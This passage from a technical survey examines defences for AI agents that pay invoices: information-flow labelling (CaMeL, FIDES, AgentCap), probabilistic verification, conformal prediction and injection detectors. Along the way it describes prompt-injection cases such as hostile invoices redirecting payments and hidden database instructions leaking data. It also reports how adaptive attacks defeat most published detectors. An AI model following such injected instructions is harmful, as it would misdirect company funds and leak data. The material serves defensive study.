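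CaMeL's low attack rates are also partly due to runs in which the agent did very little. *MetaPermit* (2026) counted 5,581 attacked runs in which CaMeL was secure but failed the user's task, and 4,706 of them contained at most two executable tool calls. The model in that test, MiniMax-M2.7, often failed to produce the complete program that CaMeL needs. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL's released code, but it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack, compared with 59 for the paper's own system.

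### What "provable" covers

Peters-Gill and colleagues define CaMeL's central guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means that an agent's tool calls must stay within a program fixed by the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data may decide which branch of the program runs but can't add a new one, because the planner finishes writing the program before any untrusted data arrive.

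The guarantee for values is weaker, because it depends on the interpreter tracking every label correctly. CaMeL has no proof that it does, and Garby and colleagues found several leaks. In the simplest, a program formats an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, and the result counts as trusted. A plan that built the payee field this way would lose the label that failure B's defence relies on.

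CaMeL can also leak data through a branch that doesn't run. Suppose a program sets a public variable to "rich" and changes it to "poor" if a secret bank balance is low. When the balance is low, CaMeL marks the variable as secret. When the balance is high, the variable keeps its value and its public label, so the program can email "rich" to an attacker, revealing that the balance is high. CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop outside the interpreter, so an attacker who can trigger many attempts can learn a secret one bit at a time from whether the policy blocked each attempt.

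Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, to rule out such leaks. They proved in Lean that secret inputs can't affect the public outputs of any LLMbda program, except through whether the program finishes. The proof also covers programs that a model writes while the agent is running, and the theorems describe the same interpreter that calls the model. An agent written in LLMbda completed 36 of 48 banking tasks with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL completed with its policies on.

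### FIDES keeps the agent's usual loop

CaMeL has to plan every step in advance. FIDES, a system from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the model choose its next step after each tool result, as an ordinary agent does. When a result contains a field with a stricter label than the model's current context, FIDES stores the field and gives the model only a variable name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model process its contents.

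Sometimes the planner needs information from the hidden text. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to one of n listed options, and record this restriction in the label. A yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit, and a choice among n options at most log₂(n) bits. Such an answer has no room for a hostile instruction, so a policy can let the planner read it, although an attacker can still make the answer wrong.

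With GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues found these completion rates in the absence of attacks:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered part of the performance lost to the policies, except in the travel setting, where the policies rarely affected the ordinary agent. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 handled variables better and raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%.

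The ordinary agent without policies allowed 152 genuine attacks, while both agents with policies allowed none. This result is limited evidence of how well the policies would protect a company, because Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted whenever at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company has to label its data without knowing where the attacks will come from. The mathematical guarantee also covers only direct flows of secret data. An observer who sees which tools the agent calls may still infer something about the secrets that influenced its choices.

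Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework in May 2026 as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that the software treats output from any unlabelled tool as trusted and public. This default is convenient for developers who write all their own tools, but dangerous with plugins, because a hostile author can leave the label out. Operators who install strangers' plugins should label the plugins' output as untrusted.

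### AgentCap checks arguments at the gate

AgentCap, from November 2026, needs neither a special planner nor a quarantined model. Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, put a gate between an ordinary agent and its tools. The gate issues permission for a call only if it meets seven conditions:

1. The gate hasn't shut the agent out for earlier suspicious behaviour.
2. The policy's catalogue includes the tool.
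3. Every protected argument has an acceptable origin.
4. The policy allows the tool for the purpose that the model has stated.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent holds permission for any step that must come first, such as checking the balance.
7. The new permission wouldn't complete a forbidden combination, such as reading customer data and sending messages outside the company.

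The permission is a signed token, which a second component checks before forwarding the call. In Suresh and Gao's sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The model supplies the purpose in the fourth condition, so a manipulated model can supply a false one.

The third condition blocks the payment in failure B. AgentCap records the source of each value the agent receives and rejects a protected argument that appeared only in untrusted data. If the user asks the agent to pay Keller Paper, that name is acceptable even though it's also in the invoice. "Northgate Ltd" appears only in the invoice, so the gate refuses the payment.

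AgentCap also withdraws permissions from an agent that behaves suspiciously. The trust score t starts at 0.8. A refused or abnormal call multiplies it by 0.7, and a normal one raises it slightly:

t′ = t + 0.01 × (1 − t)

Three bad calls in a row lower the score to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. The agent loses its write permissions after the second and all permissions after the third. This limits an agent that keeps probing for gaps, but it also gives attackers a way to stop the company's payments. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for sending money, so a hostile invoice that triggers a single refusal blocks further payments. The agent then needs 79 normal calls to get back to 0.8 at the default recovery rate.

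Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on all 949 attacked runs in AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 attacks:

| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without and with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6%, 5.1% | 73.6%, 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2%, 0.0% | 75.7%, 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2%, 8.6% | 74.1%, 69.9% |
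| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0%, 0.0% | 73.0%, 69.9% |

Without an attack, AgentCap reduced task completion by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points. In a direct comparison on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent stopped about as many attacks as AgentCap but completed only 59.6% of tasks under attack. Progent's generated policies often allowed only the argument values that the model had predicted.

The attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o fell into three groups. Some aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which a gate on tool calls doesn't check. Others changed an argument that the policy didn't protect. The rest used a protected argument, but its hostile value had come from an unlabelled field.

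Suresh and Gao didn't repeat the benchmarks with individual conditions removed, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from checking the origin of arguments. The closest evidence is a small scenario in which AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls, while a version with only time and budget limits let eight calls through before the budget ran out. Each benchmark result comes from a single run, and no attacker adapted to the defence. Suresh and Gao had the benchmark's task descriptions when they wrote the policies, so an operator who faces less predictable tasks should expect to block more legitimate calls and allow more malicious ones.

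### When the payee has to come from the invoice

The defence has worked so far because the user named the payee. But the company in the example wants to say "pay today's invoices" and let the agent find the names. Keller Paper's name then comes only from an untrusted invoice, just like Northgate's. A strict rule blocks both payments, and a rule that accepts payees from invoices allows both.

Garby and colleagues measured this dilemma. Their language has an operation called endorsement, which lets a plan explicitly relabel an untrusted value as trusted. Without it, completed banking tasks fell from 36 to 30 out of 48 with the model Qwen3.7-plus, and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. With it, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't distinguish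 an honest instruction from a hostile one when both would arrive in the same file, and CaMeL's developers regard this case as outside what their system should prevent.

The company can separate them because it has a second source of information, its register of suppliers. The agent uses the name on the invoice only to find an entry in the register, and the runtime takes the account number from that entry. This is a limited form of endorsement. With 200 suppliers in the register, the invoice can supply fewer than 8 bits of information, so it can cause the agent to pick the wrong supplier but can't introduce a new account.

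An approved supplier could still exploit that remaining choice. Costa and colleagues' sets of possible writers can prevent this, though their own experiments used only the labels "trusted" and "untrusted". Let W(v) be the set of parties who could have influenced a value v. The runtime pays supplier s only if

W(payee) ⊆ {company, s} and W(amount) ⊆ {company, s}

Nobody except the company and the supplier who receives the money may have influenced the payment. In practice, the rule works like this:

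| What the quarantined model read | Payee it returned | Possible writers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keller Paper's invoice | Keller Paper | Keller Paper | Pay the registered account |
| An invoice from an unknown sender | Northgate Ltd | Unknown sender | Ask a person, because the register has no such entry |
| An invoice from an unknown sender | Keller Paper | Unknown sender | Refuse |
| Invoices from Keller Paper and Marsh Freight together | Marsh Freight | Both suppliers | Refuse |

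The last row stops Marsh Freight from collecting Keller Paper's money. It would also block a legitimate payment to Marsh Freight, so the plan has to give the quarantined model one invoice at a time.

The runtime also needs reliable evidence of who sent each invoice. Mail servers can check that a message comes from the domain it names, and Costa and colleagues suggest using this check as a source of labels. If a thief breaks into Keller Paper's mailbox and sends an invoice, the message passes the check, but the money still goes to Keller Paper's registered account. The thief's best remaining option is to get that account changed, so a person should confirm any change by calling a number the company already has.

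All of this takes staff time, because someone has to keep the register up to date and approve each new supplier before the first payment. Suppliers who send invoices through another company or from a new domain will trigger false alarms. The work seems reasonable for a business that pays the same few dozen suppliers every month. There would be much more of it for an agent that shops at places its owner has never used before.

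### Choices that depend on untrusted data

A plan might be to pay an invoice immediately if it's urgent and schedule it for later otherwise. The sender can then decide when the company pays by writing "urgent" on the invoice. This doesn't violate control-flow integrity, because both branches were in the plan from the beginning.

The damage depends on what the branches contain. In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. CaMeL's planner sometimes wrote a loop that could call any of several tools depending on the file's text. The plan then included every possible action, so the attacker could choose freely among them. With the policy checks off, this allowed two attacks that separating the models should have stopped.

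Longer tasks give an attacker more such choices. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) compares CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo with plans for operating a computer through its screen. The AgentDojo plans averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches, 1.9 of which depended on a model's answer. Plans in the system designed for computer use averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, 24.2 of which depended on a model's answer.

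If the runtime treated every call inside a branch as untrusted whenever the condition was untrusted, it would block many legitimate plans. Another approach is to check the plan before it runs. *CaMeLoT* (2026) translates CaMeL's program for a model checker, a tool that explores all possible paths through the program and tests them against chosen rules. A value counts as untrusted if its origin isn't certain in advance. Before the agent acts, the operator can then reject a plan that might pay an untrusted payee.

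### Labels that disappear between agents

A label protects the company only if it stays attached to the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The first agent fetched the data from a database, where the researchers had hidden an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The second, an orchestrator that delegates work to the others, had a model summarise the data, then put the summary in its request to the third. The third agent treated this request as its user's instruction, so its planner read the hidden text and added sending the email to its plan.

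Each agent followed its own rules, but the combined system still leaked the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that the problem extends beyond their example. If agents can freely put tool results into requests to one another, and at least one tool returns untrusted data, then at least one user request will let that data change the system's plan.

The paper's solution, multi-CaMeL, sends the instruction and the data separately. Only the instruction reaches the receiving planner, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result. No attack succeeded against it in testing. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents, CaMeL alone lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest.

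Labels can disappear in the same way when an agent saves a note for a later session. If the runtime stores the text of an invoice without its label, the agent may treat it as the company's own record in the next session. AgentCap doesn't yet track origins across sessions.

### The guarantee and who must be trusted

With its policies on, a system like CaMeL is meant to guarantee that untrusted data can't add a tool call to the plan and that no call runs if the labels on its arguments break the policy. As with ordinary policy rules, a more persuasive injection doesn't improve the attacker's chances. AgentCap guarantees only that each call meets its configured policy, because the model that chooses the calls still reads the hostile text.

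Both guarantees depend on correct labels at every source, a correct policy, and an interpreter or gate that loses no labels. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) names three further assumptions common to this kind of defence: the user, the planner's model and the tools' code are trustworthy.

Plugins weaken these assumptions. To learn how to use a plugin, the planner reads the skill's instructions or the server's tool descriptions as trusted text. A hostile author can place an attack there, and the planner will write it into the plan. The checks on arguments still apply, so a payment to an account outside the register would fail. But separating planning from reading doesn't stop an attack in text that the planner has to read. The company therefore has to review a plugin's instructions before installing it, or rely on someone else's review.

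### Failures A and C

In failure A, the stolen credentials never receive a label, because label tracking does not extend into the tool's own code. The confidentiality policy would help only if the script returned the credentials to the agent and the agent then tried to send them.

In failure C, 1,250.00 and 125,000 would get the same label because both come from the same genuine invoice. If the supplier sends a structured electronic invoice, the plan can copy the amount with ordinary code and avoid the model's mistake. A scanned invoice still needs a model to read it, and a label can't show whether the model read the number correctly.

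## Probabilistic verification: bounding how often the model goes wrong

Failure C begins when the model misreads a number, and none of the safeguards so far can detect the error. The company can only find out how often it happens, so any claim about the model's reading is a probability. Part of the uncertainty comes from the model's output, because the runtime usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. The same invoice can therefore produce 1250 on one run and 125000 on the next. The rest comes from not knowing which invoices will arrive. Setting the model's temperature to zero makes the runtime always pick the most likely token, but the model will still misread some future invoices.

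Probabilistic verification tries to set a reliable limit on how often such errors happen, for example that the agent pays the wrong amount on at most one invoice in 1,000. The limit can be estimated from the model's token probabilities, records of the agent's behaviour, or error counts in tests.

### A Markov chain for paying an invoice

A discrete-time Markov chain describes a process that moves between states at random, one step at a time. It consists of a set of states, a starting state, and a probability for each possible step. The probabilities of the steps out of a state add up to one and depend only on that state, not on how the process reached it. Each state is labeled with the facts that are true in it.

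Suppose the agent should look up a supplier in the company's register before it pays. Its behaviour could form this chain:

| From | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the invoice | Reading the invoice again | 0.400 |
| Reading the invoice | Supplier checked | 0.592 |
| Reading the invoice | Paid without a check | 0.008 |
| Supplier checked | Paid after a check | 1.000 |

The company wants the chance of paying before checking to be below 1%. In probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a language for such requirements, this is:

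P<0.01 [ not checked U paid ]

The U stands for "until". The formula is true if the agent has less than a 1% chance of reaching a payment before the supplier has been checked.

Let x be the chance of this from the starting state. The agent can pay unchecked immediately, or read the invoice again and face the same chance x as before. If it checks the supplier, the chance drops to zero. Therefore:

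x = 0.008 + 0.400x, so x = 0.008 / 0.600 ≈ 0.0133

The agent has a 1.33% chance of ever paying unchecked, so it fails the requirement, even though the chance at any one step is never more than 0.8%. The total is higher because every rereading gives the agent another opportunity to make the mistake. A bounded query counts only a fixed number of steps. Within two steps, the chance is 0.008 + 0.400 × 0.008, or 1.12%.

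A larger chain has one such equation for each state, and a program called a probabilistic model checker solves them. The solution is only as accurate as the probabilities in the table.

### Computing the chain from the model

A language model is a Markov chain if each state is the entire text so far, because the next-token probabilities depend only on that text. But the chain is enormous. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a text has about a billion possible two-token continuations.

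Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, make the chain smaller by cutting off unlikely continuations. At each step, their tool LLMCHECKER keeps the likeliest tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold α, and never more than k tokens. It sends the remaining probability to a terminal state, where the text stops. A scoring program then gives every text a number, such as how strongly its words lean male or female, and a model checker computes the chance of reaching a given score. These are some of the results for five new tokens:

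| Opening text | Model | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The player won because" | Mistral-7B | Leans male | 3.65% |
| "The player won because" | Mistral-7B | Leans female | 0.30% |
| "Lolita, light of my life," | Gemma-2B | Closely matches the novel | 6% |
| "Lolita, light of my life," | Gemma-7B | Closely matches the novel | 33% |

The first of these results required a chain of 255,085 states and more than 13 hours of computing for five tokens from a small model.

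Because of the cut-off, these figures are only lower bounds. The Mistral-7B runs used α = 0.8, so each step could discard up to a fifth of the probability, or more if the limit of k tokens applied first. Discarding a fifth at each of five steps would remove about 67% of the probability (1 − 0.8⁵), and some of the discarded texts may lean male too. In a smaller test over two tokens, Gross and colleagues computed a probability of 0.4% with a limit of nine tokens per step and 0.5% with a limit of 32,000.

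The cut-off is most likely to drop rare errors, and payment errors are rare. In the earlier constrained-decoding example, the model gave 1250 a probability of 0.90 and 125000 a probability of 0.10. With α = 0.9, LLMCHECKER would keep only 1250 and compute a zero chance of overpaying.

### Bounds that include the discarded texts

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, avoid this problem by computing an upper bound as well as a lower one. Their verifier always extends the likeliest unfinished text, and a fixed checking program decides whether each finished text is acceptable. At any point:

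lower bound = total probability of finished texts that pass

upper bound = 1 − total probability of finished texts that fail

In the payment example, BEAVER would check 1250 first and bound the chance of a correct amount between 90% and 100%. After it checked 125000, both bounds would be 90%. The bounds are sound no matter how early the user stops. When BEAVER drops unlikely tokens to save time, it counts their probability in the upper bound.

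Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts for each of three tasks. They called a prompt risky if the chance of an acceptable response was below 90%. On a test for toxic language, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a verifier that drew random responses, using less than a quarter of the computation. But it left many prompts undecided. On a test for insecure code with the model Qwen3-4B, BEAVER classified 103 prompts as risky and 54 as safe, and couldn't classify the other 143 within its limits.

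Each prompt took about two minutes, and responses were limited to 32 tokens, which is about the length of a payment call. But many current models reason at length before they write the call, and the payment amount depends on that reasoning. Wadhwa and colleagues handled this by sampling the reasoning and computing bounds only for the answer that followed. They tested two reasoning models on code. Of the reasoning samples that contained an acceptable draft, 49% led to a risky answer for one model and 22% for the other. A reviewer who approves the reasoning therefore can't assume that the answer will match it.

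BEAVER needs the model's full next-token probabilities. The developer of a closed model could run it, but a company that uses the model only through the developer's service can't, so the company has to work from the agent's visible behaviour.

### Learning the chain from past runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) builds a Markov chain from recorded runs, without looking inside the model. Someone who knows the task chooses a few yes-or-no facts, and each possible combination of answers becomes a state. For a household robot, the facts could be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away for too long. The software then counts how often each state followed another. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of those cases, so the estimated probability of this step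 is 16.85%.

Some possible steps may never occur in the records. To avoid treating them as impossible, ProbGuard can add one to the count of every step that makes physical sense:

probability of a step = (times it occurred + 1) / (times the agent left the state + number of possible steps)

While the agent works, a monitor looks up the probability that it will stay safe from its current state. If the probability is below a threshold θ, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. Wang and colleagues tested both responses on simulated household tasks with the model GPT-4o-mini:

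| Response | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent at 0.9 prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but mostly because the agent rarely finished anything. Warnings were a better compromise and removed about 65% of the unsafe runs. Dantas and colleagues cite this figure when they call runtime monitoring the most mature way of enforcing rules on agents.

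False alarms were a serious problem in a second test, which used a driving simulator. At a threshold of 0.7, the monitor warned of violations up to 38.66 seconds in advance, but it also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At 0.5, it raised one in 75% of them. Only the lowest threshold, 0.3, gave no false alarms, but its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, and the shortest were too late to act on.

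With enough recorded runs, ProbGuard also guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ, that the probability from its learned chain is within ε of the true one. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Wang and colleagues calculated that the driving scenarios would need 185 to 1,016 runs, and the household tasks, for which they wanted a stronger form of the guarantee, would need 530 to about 100,000. The experiments used 30, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the results in the table, which are ordinary test results.

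Even with enough runs, an error of up to 10 percentage points is far too large for the invoice plugin. If the learned chain gave a 1% chance of an unchecked payment, the true chance could be as high as 11%.

The bound also assumes that the chosen states include everything that affects the next step. A chain with a single state for "invoice read" gives an ordinary invoice and a hostile one the same chance of a wrong payment. More runs don't correct this, because the estimated chance converges on an average over both kinds of invoice.

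*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a related monitor that updates its model while the agent works. The model is a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choices from their random results. An operator can then compute the highest probability of an outcome under any choices the agent might make. Koohestani demonstrated the monitor on an agent that repairs software, with states defined by hand, but did not measure whether it made the agent safer. To rule out a harmful sequence of calls, however unlikely, an operator can instead have a solver search for one before the plugin loads.

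### Counting errors in tests

The simplest method works with any model, open or closed. The company runs the agent on many test invoices and counts the mistakes. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance would be only 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 3,000 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. An agent that makes 10,000 calls a day could still fail about 10 times a day without contradicting the test. At that rate, a company that pays 20 invoices a day would make about one wrong payment every 50 days.

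The Clopper–Pearson bound extends this calculation to tests with failures. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, use it to estimate how often a tool such as a detector of personal data goes wrong. For 3,000 trials it gives:

| Failures in the test | 95% upper bound | Failures a day at 10,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 10 |
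| 1 | 0.16% | 16 |
| 3 | 0.26% | 26 |
| 10 | 0.56% | 56 |

Showing that an agent fails less often requires proportionally more trials. To show with 95% confidence that an agent with 10,000 calls a day fails an average of at most once a day, a company would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. For at most one failure a year, it would need about 11 million.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Running the agent 3,000 times on one invoice measures its error rate only on that invoice. A hundred runs on each of 30 invoices provide little evidence about how it handles a supplier whose layout isn't among them. Repeated testing can also mislead. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a skill's instructions, all with a failure rate of 0.1%, and keeps any that passes all 3,000 trials. Each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes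 is about 64%.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues use measured error rates in the permission check. An ordinary policy engine needs a definite yes or no for every fact, so uncertain facts require a cut-off. Suppose a detector gives two messages a 45% and a 25% chance of containing company secrets. With a cut-off of 50%, the engine treats both as harmless and lets the agent send them to an outside service. But the chance that at least one contains secrets could be as high as 70%. Their monitor computes an upper bound on this chance and blocks the call if the bound exceeds the operator's limit.

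In a test on recorded command-line tasks with a limit of 50%, this monitor blocked every violation, while the best fixed cut-off blocked 70%. Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the detectors' error rates at random, so the test shows that the calculation works but not how well any real detector would do. On long tasks, the upper bound can rise to 100%, and the monitor then blocks even safe actions.

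### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each invoice a set of possible amounts instead of one. The set contains the correct amount with a chosen probability, such as 99%. This helps the company identify which invoices need a second look, which it can't do from an average error rate.

The company first needs calibration cases, which are past invoices with known correct amounts. For each one, it calculates a score that is high when the model did badly, such as one minus the probability the model gave to the correct amount. The company then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and finds the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration cases and α is the permitted error rate. For 999 invoices and an error rate of 1%, this is the 990th score. The set for a new invoice contains every amount whose score is no higher than that.

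Suppose the 990th score is 0.95. The set then includes every amount the model gives a probability of at least 0.05. If the model gives 1250 a probability of 0.90 and 125000 a probability of 0.10, both are in the set, and the runtime should ask a person. It pays automatically only when the set contains exactly one amount. With a closed model, the company could have it read each invoice 20 times and use the share of readings that gave an amount in place of that amount's probability.

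The 99% applies to all invoices together, and the error rate can be higher among those the agent pays automatically. If half of the invoices produce a single amount, all of the permitted errors could be in that half, so up to 2% of the automatic payments could be wrong.

Conformal prediction needs no assumption about how the model works, but it assumes that the new invoice and the calibration invoices are exchangeable, meaning roughly that the new one could just as well have been among the old ones. A new supplier with an unfamiliar layout may break this assumption, and an attacker who writes an invoice to mislead the model certainly does. Wang and colleagues mention earlier research that uses conformal prediction to forecast a system's future states, and these forecasts depend on the same assumption.

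### Models that check other models

A company can also have another model screen the agent's inputs or outputs. A judge model is a general language model that grades text according to written instructions, and a classifier is usually a smaller model trained for one decision, such as whether a page contains a prompt injection.

For *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the browser company Perplexity and two universities collected 38,675 pairs of web pages. The pages in each pair are identical except that one contains an injection, in most cases copied from a real website. The table shows results for pages in HTML. *BrowseSafe++* reports each detector's accuracy and false-alarm rate, which together give the approximate share of missed attacks.

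| Detector | False alarms on clean pages | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, a small classifier trained on such pairs | 1.35% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra as a judge | 14.32% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 as a judge | 20.99% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge | 4.03% | 20% |

The classifier leads partly because it was trained on pages from the same collection. It also did worse when it received the pages as plain formatted text, with 7.40% false alarms and about 6% missed attacks. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify at least a quarter of the pages, so an operator has to decide what the runtime should do when the judge returns no answer.

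Even a low false-alarm rate can create a lot of work when attacks are rare. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 is hostile and the detectors perform as well on invoices as on web pages. GPT-6 Astra would flag about 143 genuine invoices for each hostile one, and BrowseSafe-Guard about 13.

Chen and colleagues also had most of the models carry out tasks on the attacked pages. Some models followed injections that they had recognised when asked to look for them. A model's score as a detector is therefore a poor guide to how safely it will act as an agent. It may be worth running a separate check for injections, even if the same model does the checking.

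### Attackers who adapt

A miss rate of 2% means that a detector misses 2% of the attacks in a particular collection, but an attacker can use attacks from outside that collection. If each new attempt had an independent 2% chance of getting past the detector, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A capable attacker does better by learning from each failure, and can then reuse the successful text against every company that uses the same detector.

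*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Some aim to stop prompt injections and others to stop users from getting harmful answers. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the adapted attacks had a success rate above 90% against most of the 12.

| Defence against prompt injection | Type | Success of adaptive attacks |
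|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Special prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Special prompt | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Specially trained model | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Classifier | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | Above 90% |
| Model Armor | Commercial detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |

With fixed attacks, the success rate was 2% against MetaSecAlign and as low as 1% against the two special prompts. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants succeeded in every one of a selected group of scenarios, while the automated attack succeeded in 69% of them. People may therefore find a weakness even when an automated test finds none.

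The models in that study are now old, but later work shows the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks:

- *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on a small Qwen model. On average, the strongest fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%.
- In *BrowseSafe++*, injections that had worked on only a few percent of tasks succeeded on 78.79% on average after an automated attacker revised them for each agent.
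- Adaptive attacks compromised web agents in about 92% of cases, averaged over ten or more defences, in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026).
- *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that the most robust model it tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, and 66% with the largest budget.

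These percentages can't be compared, because the tasks and the attackers' resources differ. The result for Gemini 4 Argon suggests that a strong current model can withstand many adaptive attacks without a separate defence. It also shows why a resistance rate means little unless the number of attempts is also given.

A failed adaptive attack is weak evidence of safety. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a way of training agents to resist injections, reports that an automated attacker made no progress against most of the models and defences. The attacker needed occasional successes to learn from and never got any. The paper therefore doesn't count these runs as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

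Statistical guarantees can exclude attackers by assumption. Solko-Breslin and colleagues explicitly assume that nobody can influence how often the tools in their calculation fail, either because the tools receive only trusted inputs or because they are themselves robust. An invoice from a stranger is not a trusted input, and Nasr and colleagues' results give little reason to assume that a detector is robust.

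### What a bounded rate covers

A well-supported claim about the invoice plugin could be: "With 95% confidence, this version of the model, with version 1.4.0 of the plugin, misreads the amount on at most 0.1% of invoices like those we received last year." The claim holds only for one model, one set of instructions and one kind of input. Even then, it has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the number comes from a learned chain, it also depends on the choice of states.

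Before the agent is in use, tests establish a bound on how often the model goes wrong, but this bound doesn't stop any particular error. A monitor like ProbGuard's can act on an estimate while the agent works, but its alarm is also a prediction and can be wrong.

When a model's weights are closed, a company can't run the exact calculations of BEAVER and LLMCHECKER, and it also can't hash the model to detect changes, as it can with a plugin's folder. If the provider changes the model under the same name, the old test results no longer apply, and the company may not know. Where the provider offers fixed versions, the company should use one. It can also repeat a small part of the test every day to notice large changes, though a few dozen invoices are too few to reveal a rise in the error rate from 0.1% to 0.5%.

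With open weights, the company can keep the exact model it tested, but next year's invoices may still differ from last year's.

### Testing for the three failures

In failure A, a test of payment accuracy gives the same result before and after the malicious update, because the script steals the credentials without affecting the payments. A monitor could detect the theft only if its states included the files and connections that the script uses. Even then, records from the old version would contain no such theft, so a chain learned from them could not assign it a reliable probability. A rule that forbids the connection outright is simpler and stronger.

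For failure B, the company could test the agent on 3,000 invoices with known injections and find that it never pays the attacker. The 0.1% bound would then apply to injections like those in the test, but not to an invoice from someone who has tried hundreds of versions. Limiting how many invoices a stranger can submit, and giving the sender no automatic reply to learn from, makes this trial and error harder. But the plugin is public, and if the model is too, the attacker can practise on a private copy and send the company only the version that works. A detector is still worth having against less careful attackers, as long as the company doesn't relax its rules about payees because of it.

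These methods suit Failure C best, because no one is trying to cause it. The company's accounts already contain the correct amounts for past invoices, so 150 working days at 20 invoices a day provide 3,000 test cases. If the invoices come from a few dozen suppliers, the cases aren't fully independent, because a layout that confuses the model once will probably confuse it again. The company should also look at the results for each supplier. For new invoices, it can have the model read each one several times and ask a person when the readings differ, although a model can make the same mistake every time.

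The cost of an error matters as much as its frequency. Paying 125,000 euros instead of 1,250 loses 123,750 euros until the supplier returns the money. At an error rate of 0.1%, the average loss is about 124 euros per invoice of this size, more than most companies would pay to have a person check the number. The 2,000-euro limit from the earlier payment policy caps the loss from any single error at 2,000 euros, which reduces the average to at most 2 euros per invoice.

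## Capability containment at run time: limiting what a plugin can reach

Tests and payment limits deal with the calls the model writes. In failure A, the invoice plugin's own script steals the credentials without any tool call, so the company also needs to limit the running code. Capability containment does this by restricting which files, hosts and tools a plugin can reach.

Many plugins run without a restriction on what they can reach. When Bhardwaj surveyed the main plugin ecosystems in February 2026, none had a formal capability model that restricted a plugin to the capabilities it declared.

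### Access that someone has to hand over

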